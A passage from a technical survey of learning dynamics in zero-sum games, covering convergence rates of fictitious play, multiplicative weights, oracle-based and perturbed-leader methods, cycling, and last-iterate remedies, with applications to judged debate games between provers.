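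Even if an oracle supplies each best response in one step, fictitious play can take exponentially many rounds. Consider the game about a formula's last satisfying assignment, in which the final digit of the later of two valid submissions decides the verdict. Suppose the formula has 100 variables and every assignment satisfies it. The yes-prover could win every round by submitting all ones, but in fictitious play any assignment that ends in 1 and comes after all the no-prover's past submissions is a best response. If both provers break ties in favour of the earliest assignment, each moves just past the other's latest submission, and they need about 2^100 rounds to reach the end of the list. Until then, each prover has a later assignment that would have beaten all the opponent's past submissions, so the gap stays at its maximum of 1. A tiny penalty for later assignments would remove the ties,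 but play would be just as slow. With random tie-breaking, each new submission skips half of the remaining assignments on average, and the yes-prover typically reaches the last one in under a hundred rounds.

The 2026 construction shows that fictitious play can converge slowly even in a small game. A short program can extend the construction to a large game by storing the 76 by 76 table and adding 2^100 strategies so bad that neither player ever chooses them, and the gap still falls as t^(−1/8). A game in the family that had about 2^100 strategies without this padding would have k near 2^50, and if the constants were 1, reaching even a gap of 0.5 would take about 2^(2^50) rounds. However, the theorem concerns payoff matrices and does not establish that a short program could compute the entries of one that large.

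Fictitious play gets close to equilibrium much faster in some other games of the same size. In the game of guessing a 100-bit number, the payoff matrix is the identity matrix with 2^100 rows. With ties broken in a fixed order, the gap reaches 0.01 after on the order of 10,000 rounds, because the bound for diagonal matrices doesn't depend on size. But telling this game from one that the guesser always loses requires an accuracy of about 2^−101, which would take about 2^202 rounds at the rate t^(−1/2).

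Players can also keep choosing the wrong moves for a very long time after the gap becomes small. Brandt and colleagues construct a game with three moves where the second beats the first by 1 and the third beats both others by only 2^−k. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the third move. If they open with the first, they switch to the second and stay with it until round 2^k. Meanwhile, the gap after t rounds falls as 2/t. For k = 100, the gap is 0.002 after a thousand rounds, but the players don't choose the equilibrium move until round 2^100.

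Worst-case rates therefore don't predict how well fictitious play will do in a particular judged game. Brandt and colleagues cite work by Conitzer in which fictitious play quickly found good approximations in random games, but the payoffs in a judged game are far from random. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono leave open which properties of a game guarantee convergence at the rate t^(−1/2).

### Faster variants

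Harris proved in 1998 that the gap falls as 1/t if the players adjust their frequencies continuously instead of in rounds. This is hard to turn into a practical algorithm because going back to separate rounds slows convergence. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead move the players towards their current best responses by whatever distance makes the gap smallest. Without a minimum step, this method can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start at rock move two thirds of the way to paper, where paper and scissors tie as best responses. If they pick paper again, the best step length is zero and they never move again. Markakis and Santorinaios prove that with a small minimum step, the gap falls as 1/t, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. In their experiments on random games, the gap was roughly proportional to n/t, which would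 be far too slow for 2^100 strategies.

Optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest move twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gives a convergence rate of 1/t in games with two strategies per player and a single equilibrium that mixes both. It also reports the same behaviour over 10,000 rounds in experiments with 15 strategies per player. Neither variant would speed up the climb through the assignments, since each new best response would still be only one step further along.

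Smoothed fictitious play spreads probability over all strategies that do about equally well. It chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(q/τ), where q is the strategy's expected payoff and τ is a temperature that controls the amount of randomness. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) proves that a version of it reaches a gap of ε in about 1/ε² rounds if players know the payoffs and see each other's mixed strategies. If they see only their own winnings, the bound rises to slightly more than (1/ε)^8, which is about 10^16 rounds for a gap of 0.01 if the constants are 1. The smoothing adds at most ε to the gap if τ is no larger than ε/(2 ln N), where N is the number of strategies. For N = 2^100 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.00007. Setting the temperature that low is easy, but the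 player still has to draw from a distribution over 2^100 strategies.

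## No-regret learning when strategies are exponentially many

Fictitious play can take exponentially many rounds because each player plays a single highest-scoring strategy each round. No-regret algorithms spread probability over many strategies, and the number of rounds they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, N. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation per round.

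### Regret and average strategies

Suppose the players use mixed strategies x_t and y_t in round t. The row player's average regret after T rounds is how much more per round the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned:

R₁ = max over x of (average of u(x, y_t)) − average of u(x_t, y_t)

The column player wants the payoff to be low, so the corresponding formula is:

R₂ = average of u(x_t, y_t) − min over y of (average of u(x_t, y))

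A no-regret algorithm keeps its average regret close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play doesn't guarantee this. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice and win every round, so the player earns −1 per round. Either always playing heads or always playing tails would have earned at least 0 per round on average, so the player's average regret is at least 1. An opponent can exploit any deterministic rule in the same way, so no-regret algorithms have to randomise.

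If both players have low regret, their average strategies x̄ and ȳ are close to equilibrium, as Freund and Schapire showed in 1999. The payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so a fixed x earns the same on average against y_1, …, y_T as it earns against ȳ. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

R₁ + R₂ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) = gap(x̄, ȳ)

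The duality gap of the average strategies is therefore the sum of the two average regrets, and their exploitability is half that sum. This holds for any payoff matrix and any pair of learning rules, but it gives no information about the last iterate.

### Multiplicative weights

The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. It starts with equal weights on all pure strategies and each round draws one with probability proportional to its weight. After the round it multiplies every strategy's weight by β^loss, including those the player didn't choose, so a strategy with zero loss keeps its weight. Here β is slightly below 1, and the loss, between 0 and 1, is what that strategy would have lost against the opponent's move.

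To bound the regret, write β as e^(−η) and compare the weight of the best strategy with the total. If the player's expected losses add up to L over T rounds, the total weight falls from N to at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T). The best fixed strategy, with a total loss of L*, has weight e^(−ηL*). One weight can't exceed the total, and taking logarithms gives:

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT

Setting η to √(ln N / T) limits the total regret to 2√(T ln N). N appears only inside a logarithm because the best strategy starts with a share of 1/N and its share can grow exponentially.

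Fortnow and colleagues use a version of multiplicative weights in which the average regret is at most 3√(ln N / T). The other player best-responds to the current mixed strategy in every round and so has no positive regret. The gap of the average strategies is then at most ε after 9 ln N / ε² rounds, which is about 62,000 rounds for N = 2^100 and ε = 0.1. If both players use multiplicative weights, the gap after the same number of rounds is at most 0.2, which means an exploitability of at most 0.1.

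This is a large improvement over fictitious play, which could need about 2^100 rounds in the game about a formula's last satisfying assignment. Suppose again that every assignment to the 100 variables satisfies the formula, and that the yes-prover uses multiplicative weights against a best-responding no-prover. The no-prover always submits the second-to-last assignment, which only the last one, all ones, can beat. All ones starts with probability 2^−100, but every other assignment loses about 4.5% of its weight per round. After about 1,500 rounds, the yes-prover submits all ones half the time, and soon afterwards almost always. The average regret over 62,000 rounds is about 0.024.

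However, each of those rounds requires an update to 2^100 weights, which is far more than any computer could carry out.

### Short mixtures

By the sampling theorem, a list of about 3,500 pure strategies is enough to write down a good strategy when N is 2^100 and ε is 0.1, so the difficulty isn't the length of the description.

The proof draws a list of k strategies at random from an optimal mixed strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the list's average payoff against any one reply falls more than ε below the value with probability at most e^(−2kε²). The opponent has N replies, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most N·e^(−2kε²). This bound is below 1 when k exceeds ln N / (2ε²), so at least one list of that length has an average payoff no more than ε below the value against every reply.

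Here N is the number of replies the opponent has. In the game where one player chooses an assignment and the other chooses one of a million clauses, about 700 assignments are enough for ε = 0.1, however many variables the formula has.

A list of 3,500 messages of 100 bits each takes up about 44 kilobytes. But there are about 2^350,000 such lists, and the proof doesn't show which of them work. Multiplicative weights produces a usable list, because the other player's best responses during the run form a near-optimal mixture. That list has about 62,000 entries, 18 times as many as the sampling theorem requires.

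### Best-response oracles

A natural way to avoid storing the weights is to assume that each player can get best responses without computing them. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) gives the players two oracles. A value oracle returns any single payoff. A best-response oracle takes a list of the opponent's pure strategies with their probabilities and returns a best response. Each call counts as one step, and the time players take to write the lists also counts toward the running time.

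With only the value oracle, finding a near-equilibrium takes time of order N in general. Hazan and Koren prove that best-response oracles reduce this to order √N / ε², up to logarithmic factors, and that the √N dependence is unavoidable. For N = 2^100, √N is 2^50, or about 10^15. With the constants in their theorem, the guarantee for ε = 0.1 holds after about 4 × 10^25 rounds.

The lower bound comes from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. Every string of d bits has a height, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Only one string, the peak, has no higher neighbour. The task is to find out whether the peak's height is even or odd. Climbing always reaches the peak, but the route can be extremely long. Aldous proved that even a randomised algorithm may have to look up exponentially many heights, and Scott Aaronson later sharpened the bound to about 2^(d/2)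 / d².

Hazan and Koren turn Aldous's question into a game where each player names a string and the higher one wins. If both name the peak, the payoff is 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd. Both players naming the peak is an equilibrium, so finding the value of the game answers the question.

If the opponent's list doesn't include the peak, the highest string among the listed ones and their neighbours beats everything on the list and is therefore a best response. An oracle that always answers this way moves only one step uphill each time. The players could have found the same string by looking up the neighbours' heights themselves, so they still face a long search. This gives a lower bound of √N divided by (log N)³, which is still exponential in d.

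The peak is also a best response to every such list, so an oracle that returned it would end the search immediately. The result therefore depends on which of several equally good responses the oracle returns, much as the speed of fictitious play depended on tie-breaking in the assignment game. A guarantee that assumes only that the oracle returns some best response must hold even when it returns the least helpful one.

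Hazan and Koren's algorithm for the upper bound keeps track of the leaders, the strategies that have been best in hindsight at some point so far. It also picks somewhat more than √N strategies at random, and one of them is likely to be among the last √N leaders. The algorithm competes with that strategy until the strategy leads for the last time. At most √N leaders remain after that, few enough for a variant of multiplicative weights to track without updating every weight in every round.

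### Reading the judge's program

In a succinct game, the players can read the judge's program as well as query payoffs. Fortnow and colleagues use this access to simulate multiplicative weights in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

Their algorithm stores the opponent's past moves instead of the weights. A strategy's weight depends only on those moves, so the algorithm can calculate any single weight when it needs one. In the example with 62,000 rounds and 100-bit moves, the history takes up less than a megabyte.

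The algorithm still has to draw a strategy with probability proportional to its weight. It scales the weights up to whole numbers and defines the set of pairs (i, r) where i is a strategy and r is a positive whole number no larger than i's scaled weight. The number of pairs containing a strategy equals its scaled weight, so a uniformly random pair contains each strategy with the right probability. A short computation can check whether a pair belongs to the set, and a known method uses an NP oracle to draw uniformly from any set whose membership can be checked this way.

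The algorithm finds the opponent's reply by sampling strategies from the current mixture and searching for the move that does best against the sample. A sample of 18,000 is enough to estimate the payoffs of all 2^100 moves to within 0.05, with a chance of failure below one in a hundred million. The algorithm queries the oracle to check whether any move beats at least half of the sample, then raises or lowers that threshold until it finds the maximum. This takes about 15 queries. About 100 more identify a move that reaches the maximum, with each query halving the range of candidates. Finally, the algorithm uses the oracle to check both players' strategies, and it reports failure instead of returning a bad pair.

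The pure strategies can be programs. Fortnow and colleagues let one player choose a circuit of limited size for finding satisfying assignments, while the other chooses a formula and an assignment that satisfies it. If some circuit of that size always succeeds, the algorithm can use an NP oracle to find a short list of circuits, at least three quarters of which solve any given satisfiable formula of the chosen length.

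This polynomial running time doesn't contradict the √N lower bound, because the algorithms have different kinds of access to the game. Hazan and Koren's players learn about the payoffs only from the answers to their queries, and the best-response oracle may return unhelpful answers. Fortnow and colleagues' algorithm can query its oracle with any NP question about the judge's program. If a short program computed the heights in Aldous's problem, for example, the algorithm could check whether any string's height exceeds a given number, and so find the peak in a few hundred queries. However, no known polynomial-time algorithm can replace the NP oracle.

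### Randomly perturbed oracles

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study games where a move is a piece of text, with debate as their main example. They distinguish a pure oracle, which returns a best response to the opponent's past moves, from a smooth oracle, which adds a random bonus to each strategy's total payoff before choosing the best. Follow the Perturbed Leader calls a smooth oracle once per round and plays the strategy it returns. Its expected total regret is of order √(T ln N), the same as multiplicative weights. The method goes back to James Hannan (1957), and Kalai and Vempala (2005) developed it further.

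The two algorithms are closely related. Suppose strategy i has earned s_i in total and receives a bonus g_i from a particular bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The probability that strategy j has the highest value of ηs_i + g_i is

e^(ηs_j) / (sum over i of e^(ηs_i))

This is the probability that multiplicative weights assigns to j. One call to the smooth oracle therefore draws a strategy from the multiplicative weights distribution without storing any weights.

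The bonuses also prevent the oracle's unhelpful choices behind the √N lower bound. When many strategies have the same total payoff, the oracle returns a random one of them instead of the nearest. In Aldous's problem, a random choice among the strings above the current one skips half of them on average, so repeated choices get close to the peak in about d steps.

A smooth oracle is a much stronger assumption than it may seem, because the oracle has to account for 2^100 separate random bonuses. Even if every strategy earned the same, it would have to find the largest of 2^100 unrelated random numbers. Sampling a strategy directly would be easy in that case, but not in general.

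Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for a stricter measure, internal regret, the amount a player would have gained by replacing one strategy with another every time it came up. The algorithm learns a mixture of replacement rules, such as "play k instead of i". In each round it calls a smooth oracle many times to sample good rules, then plays a mixed strategy that these rules, taken together, leave unchanged. Because applying the mixture doesn't change the player's payoff, the player's regret is no larger than the regret of the algorithm that chooses the rules. Both kinds of regret are of order √(T ln N), but the internal-regret algorithm would need about a million oracle calls per round in a run of 62,000 rounds. Internal regret matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum, so the version with one call per round is enough for a zero-sum game.

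One experiment tested the value of randomness in debates between two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, with a third copy as the judge. The debates covered 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which served as the debaters' reward.

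In the control condition, all three models always chose the most likely next word. Chen and colleagues compared this with three alternatives: adding random noise to the rewards each debater saw, sampling the debaters' words at a temperature of 0.8, and doing both. Each alternative raised the share of questions the judge answered correctly, and the combination raised it most (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). The combination also reduced the share of debates without a verdict (p = 0.035).

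This is weak evidence that smooth oracles help. With three comparisons against the same control, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017. More importantly, the experiment involved no training and measured the judge's accuracy, not regret or exploitability. The noise affected the feedback within a single debate, whereas the theorem requires a random bonus for every possible strategy. Randomness may have helped for other reasons, such as making the debaters less repetitive.

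### A perturbed oracle for a trained model

For a trained model, perturbing the parameters is more practical than giving every possible output its own bonus. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, consider a learner with d parameters. Their oracle draws one random number per parameter and returns the parameters that maximise the learner's total payoff plus the sum of each parameter times its random number. They prove that the number of rounds and oracle calls needed for an average regret of ε is polynomial in d and 1/ε, even if the payoff is neither convex nor concave in the parameters.

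The same method works for 2^100 messages if each of 100 parameters is the probability that one bit of the message is 1. The oracle then needs only 100 random bonuses, one for each bit. This doesn't contradict Hazan and Koren's lower bound, because their oracle can't use these bonuses. Agarwal and colleagues call this change to the oracle moderate, since adding a linear term should not make a hard optimisation problem much harder.

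Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the average regret falls as T^(−1/3), which *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) later improved to T^(−1/2), the best possible rate. In *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, Suggala and Netrapalli (2020) prove that in games with smooth payoffs, T calls to a perturbed best-response oracle give an accuracy of order T^(−1/2). Most of the calls can run in parallel. For example, 10,000 calls take only about 100 successive steps of 100 calls each.

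For a neural network, one call to this oracle would mean training against all past opponents, with a random linear term in the objective, until the network reached the best possible parameters. Ordinary training usually continues from the current parameters and may stop at a point where no small change helps, even if better parameters exist. In that respect it resembles the uphill steps in Aldous's problem more than the random jumps of a smooth oracle. A bound that is polynomial in d may also be of little use when d is in the billions.

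Common sources of randomness in training don't meet the theorem's conditions either. Sampling words at a positive temperature is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the network's score for each word, but those scores aren't total payoffs against past opponents. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, isn't a substitute for noise. Agarwal and colleagues use a single-neuron example to argue that such a penalty doesn't stop the best parameters from changing abruptly between rounds.

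An entropy bonus, which rewards a player for acting unpredictably, comes closer. If the objective is the total payoff against all past opponents plus 1/η times the entropy of the player's mixed strategy, the optimum is exactly the multiplicative weights distribution. A network trained to that optimum would act as a smooth oracle, but a learner that only sees the results of its own moves might never reach it. In the assignment game against the best-responding no-prover, multiplicative weights increases the weight of the all-ones assignment from the first round, although the yes-prover has almost no chance of submitting it until more than a thousand rounds later. A learner that only tried random assignments would lose every round, so it would have no evidence that any other assignment was better.

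Restricting the opponent is another way to avoid the lower bound. In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) assume that the situations a learner faces come from a distribution that gives no situation more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed distribution. Learning with an ordinary optimisation oracle is then possible, but if the learner has to commit to a strategy in advance, the time needed can still grow as σ^(−1/2). An opponent who can choose any single 100-bit message corresponds to σ = 2^−100, so the time can again reach the order of 2^50. Best-responding opponents usually concentrate on a few moves, so the assumption is a poor fit for self-play.

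### The limit on general guarantees

All these positive results depend on an oracle, and there is a general reason to expect this. Suppose a polynomial-time learner could find a near-equilibrium of every succinct game, using strategies that a computer can sample quickly. We could give it a game where player 1 submits an assignment and wins 1 if it satisfies a given formula. If the formula is satisfiable, player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1, so in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, a random draw from player 1's strategy satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.9. If ten draws all fail, the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable.

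The learner would therefore solve satisfiability, and with it every problem in NP, in randomised polynomial time. NP would then be contained in BPP, the class of questions that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3. Most computer scientists believe that this is false, but it remains a major open question. Conversely, if NP were contained in BPP, a randomised algorithm could replace the NP oracle in Fortnow and colleagues' method, which would then be a polynomial-time learner for all succinct games. Proving an unconditional guarantee for all such games would therefore also prove that NP is contained in BPP.

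The hard part of this game is finding a best response, since the opponent's move doesn't affect the payoff. Hazan and Koren's lower bound concerns a separate difficulty that remains even when best responses require no computation. Their result relies on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that learn about the game through oracles. The argument from satisfiability also covers algorithms that read the judge's program, including any form of neural network training that runs in polynomial time.

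This worst-case result implies that, unless NP is contained in BPP, every polynomial-time learner fails on some succinct games, but it doesn't identify those games or show that they are common. Many formulas that arise in practice are easy for existing satisfiability solvers, and a learner may do equally well in a particular judged game. However, the existence of a simple winning strategy doesn't guarantee success. For a satisfiable formula with 100 variables, the winning strategy is only 100 bits long, but the learner still has to find it.

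## Cycling: why the average settles and the current strategy may not

Although low regret brings the average strategies close to equilibrium, the current strategies may circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it.

### Gradient steps on the payoff xy

If the players in matching pennies show heads with probabilities p and q, the row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Writing x for 2p − 1 and y for 2q − 1 turns this into xy, with the equilibrium at x = y = 0. Suppose for now that x and y can be any numbers. The row player wants xy to be large and the column player wants it to be small, and both take a small step of size η in the direction that helps them most:

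x_{t+1} = x_t + η·y_t

y_{t+1} = y_t − η·x_t

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium, √(x² + y²), by √(1 + η²). For η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

The players always move at a right angle to the line between them and the equilibrium. If they moved continuously, they would circle it at a constant distance. But their steps have finite length, so each one follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

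Summing the second equation over T steps gives an average x of (y_0 − y_T)/(ηT). In a run of 10,000 steps with η = 0.01, the players circle the equilibrium about 16 times and finish 1.65 times as far from it as they started, but their average is less than 3% of the starting distance away from it. This requires a small enough step size. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, even the average ends up farther from the equilibrium than the starting point.

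### Multiplicative weights on matching pennies

With multiplicative weights, the strategies remain valid probabilities but still cycle. The table shows the probability of heads when each player multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(η × payoff) every round. The step size η is set high, at 0.5, so that one full cycle takes only 17 rounds.

| Round | Row player now | Column player now | Row player's average | Column player's average |
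|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Over this turn the exploitability of the current strategies rises from 0.25 to 0.49, while that of the averages falls to 0.10.

The averages settle because each player's weights depend on the sum of the other's deviations from one half. Whenever the row player favours heads, the column player's weight shifts towards tails. Over T rounds, the row player's average differs from one half by the change in the column player's ln(heads weight / tails weight), divided by 4ηT. This logarithm grows slowly. Even if the column player's probability of heads rose from 0.5 to 0.999999 over 1,000 rounds, the logarithm would change by only 13.8, and the row player's average would be within 0.007 of one half.

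Rock-paper-scissors behaves the same way. Garrido-Merchán starts two players near the uniform mix and runs multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical, measures the distance from equilibrium. After 2,000 rounds, the players' combined divergence has risen from 0.036 to 1.2, and one player's probability of playing rock has fallen from 0.4 to 0.138.

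### Recurrence, drift and chaos

These examples are typical. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called Follow the Regularized Leader, in which a player maximises total past payoff minus a penalty. A penalty based on entropy gives multiplicative weights. When players update continuously, their average regret falls quickly, and after time t it is at most a constant divided by t. But if some equilibrium uses every strategy, play from almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning it returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often.

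The proof tracks each player's total payoff for every strategy, which determines what the player does next. A strategy's payoff depends only on the opponent's mix, so a set of starting points in the space of these totals keeps its volume as it moves and can't shrink to a single point. A second quantity stays constant along every path. For multiplicative weights, it is the KL divergence from equilibrium, which corresponds to the circle's radius in the xy example. This quantity keeps the differences between the totals bounded, and by a theorem of Poincaré, a bounded flow that preserves volume must be recurrent. If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the players first abandon the strategies that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest.

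When play proceeds in separate rounds, the cycles become outward spirals. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the KL divergence from an equilibrium that uses every strategy never decreases, so play moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. Bailey and Piliouras later showed in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that the average can settle anyway. In games with two strategies per player, gradient descent with a fixed step size pushes the players away from a mixed equilibrium until, after finitely many rounds, they never both mix again, but their average regret still goes to zero.

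The current strategies are also hard to predict. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove that multiplicative weights is chaotic in the space of total payoffs. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round with step size η multiplies the area of a small region of starting points by about 1 + η², so nearby runs separate. A tiny difference doubles in on the order of 1/η² rounds, or about 100 rounds for η = 0.1 if the constant is 1. A small change at the start of training can therefore lead to a very different final strategy, though the average stays near equilibrium.

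Cycling does not affect every judged game. Suppose one player has a move that wins against every reply, as in S2P games, and uses multiplicative weights. The winning move never loses weight, while every loss shrinks the total weight. If each loss multiplies a strategy's weight by β, the player's total expected losses are at most ln N / (1 − β), however long the run. For N = 2^100 and β = 0.955, this is about 1,540. Against a best-responding opponent, the current strategy can lose with a probability above 10% in at most 15,400 rounds, and after those rounds it is safe to use. Cycling is a problem in games that require mixing, such as the game on the unsatisfiable four-clause formula. The only equilibrium of that game uses every assignment and every clause, so plain multiplicative weights drifts away from it unless it starts exactly there.

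### Optimistic updates

One remedy is to anticipate the opponent's next move. An optimistic learner assumes that the latest change in payoffs will repeat, so it counts the most recent payoffs twice and subtracts the ones before. In the xy example the row player's step becomes:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η·(2y_t − y_{t−1})

The column player makes the same change. Because play rotates around the equilibrium, the forecast tilts each step slightly towards it. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks about 160-fold over 1,000 steps instead of growing 145-fold.

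The same change turns multiplicative weights into optimistic multiplicative weights. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves that its current strategies converge to an equilibrium with a small enough constant step size. The proof covers zero-sum matrix games and smooth payoffs that are convex in one player's strategy and concave in the other's. One difficulty in the proof is that strategies can move slowly without being near equilibrium, because multiplicative updates barely change the very small probabilities found near the boundary.

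Convergence can therefore be extremely slow. Earlier work showed that for every number of rounds T, there is a two-by-two game in which the strategies after T rounds still have a duality gap above a fixed constant. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the delay for games with a single equilibrium that uses every strategy. It proves that the KL divergence falls in every round by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of the payoffs under the current strategies. A player who puts almost all probability on one strategy sees almost no variance, so progress nearly stops.

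Their bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. The factor e^(1/δ) is about 22,000 for δ = 0.1 and 2.7 × 10^43 for δ = 0.01. An equilibrium that uses all N strategies has a δ of at most 1/N, so the guarantee is useless when N is exponentially large.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues also ask whether the players come close to equilibrium at any point during the run. In two-by-two games with a mixed equilibrium, if both players start from the uniform mix, the smallest duality gap over T rounds is of order T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. But for every T there is also a game where all T pairs of strategies are at a total variation distance of at least 1/3 from the equilibrium. A developer who measures the gap could save a checkpoint with a small gap, but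 couldn't rely on it for the equilibrium probabilities.

Optimistic gradient descent avoids the dependence on δ. Its last iterate has a gap of order T^(−1/2), and variants that also pull the players back towards their starting point reach 1/T, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) recounts. But these bounds are polynomial in N, so they are still too weak for games with 2^100 strategies.

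### Regularisation towards a reference policy

Another remedy is to change the game so that it has a single equilibrium that attracts the players. *Magnetic mirror descent*, introduced by Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, does this with a reference policy ρ, the magnet. If q_t(a) is the current expected payoff of action a, the next strategy π_{t+1} is the π that maximises

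(average of q_t under π) − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t)

The first term rewards a high payoff, the second penalises distance from the magnet, and the third limits the size of the update. The solution is:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q_t(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0, this is ordinary multiplicative weights. When α is positive, the exponent 1/(1+αη) shrinks the influence of old payoffs every round.

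In the xy example, a magnet at the equilibrium divides both coordinates by 1 + αη after each gradient step. If α and η are both 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium changes by a factor of √1.01 / 1.01 per step, so it shrinks 145-fold over 1,000 steps, as fast as it grew without the magnet. More generally, Sokota and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium of the regularised game falls by a factor of at least 1 + αη per round if η is at most α and payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

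This equilibrium usually differs from that of the original game. With a uniform magnet, it is a quantal response equilibrium, in which both players mix according to e^(payoff/α), as in smoothed fictitious play. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound for such responses, which implies that exploitability is at most α·ln N. Guaranteeing exploitability of at most 0.01 through this bound when N is 2^100 requires an α of about 0.00014. With the largest permitted step size, η = α, the KL divergence then falls by a factor of e about every 48 million rounds. That number is large, but it grows only with (ln N)². Updating 2^100 probabilities in each round is a separate problem.

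The bias can make the regularised equilibrium completely different from the true one. Suppose one message out of 2^100 wins 1 and all others win 0. With a uniform magnet, the odds of choosing the winning message in the regularised equilibrium are about e^(1/α) / 2^100. For α = 0.02, the odds are about 4 × 10^−9, so the player almost never wins. For α = 0.01, the player almost always wins. A better magnet allows a larger α. If the magnet already chose the winning message once in a million tries, α = 0.02 would be more than small enough.

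Reducing α during training removes the bias, but Cai and colleagues report a rate of only about T^(−1/4). A developer can instead fix α in advance based on the required accuracy ε. Fast methods then need about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) rounds, ignoring the dependence on N, but the guarantee covers only the end of the run. Cai and colleagues object that this guarantee is too easy to meet, because any no-regret algorithm could do so by switching to its average strategy in the last round. They ask for a guarantee that holds in every round.

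A third option is to move the magnet. Rudolph and colleagues trace the use of regularisation for last-iterate convergence to work by Perolat and colleagues in 2021, which led to the regularised Nash dynamics algorithm. The algorithm approaches the regularised equilibrium, makes that the new reference policy, and repeats. In the xy example with α = 0.1, each stage reduces the distance from the true equilibrium about tenfold. In the game with one winning message and α = 0.02, the winning message's odds are only 4 × 10^−9 after the first stage, but the second stage multiplies them by e^50 again, and the player then wins almost every time.

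### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues' own method makes the average the current strategy. Each player runs a no-regret algorithm privately and, instead of playing its latest output, plays the average of all its outputs so far. The algorithm still needs to know how each strategy would have done against the opponent's latest private output, which the opponent didn't play either. Because payoffs are linear, the player can work this out. If ū_t is the list of payoffs against the opponent's average in round t, the payoffs against the opponent's latest private output are:

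u_t = t·ū_t − (t − 1)·ū_{t−1}

For example, suppose the column player in matching pennies privately chooses heads with probability 0.75 and then 0.25, but actually plays 0.75 and then the average of the two, 0.5. Heads earns the row player 0.5 in the first round and 0 in the second, so the formula gives 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is what heads would have earned against 0.25.

The private algorithms therefore behave exactly as they would in ordinary self-play, including any cycling, while the strategies the players actually use converge. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private algorithm and payoffs between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than 4·ln N / T by deviating in any round T, regardless of δ. For N = 2^100, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 2,800 rounds, compared with 62,000 for plain multiplicative weights against a best-responding opponent.

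The method requires payoffs to be linear in each player's strategy. Every player must use it, and each must see the payoffs of all strategies, including those not played. Cai and colleagues add a safeguard against opponents who don't cooperate, which lets a player switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if their regret grows faster than the theorem allows. The method also has to calculate the average, so it doesn't help when the average is hard to calculate.

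### When players see only sampled payoffs

A player who sees only the payoff of the move just played learns much more slowly, and learning is slower still if the current strategy itself has to converge. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the players don't observe each other's moves, the gap of the current strategy can't in general fall faster than T^(−1/4), whereas the gap of the average can fall at T^(−1/2).

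The proof uses two two-by-two games that differ only in the first row, where each payoff differs by 2ε. The column player's equilibrium strategy is the same in both games and makes the row player's two actions equally good. The row player can therefore tell the games apart only while the column player is some distance d from equilibrium, and needs about 1/(dε)² rounds to do so. If the last iterate converges, d must shrink along with ε, which raises the number of rounds to about 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, that is 10^8 rounds instead of 10^4.

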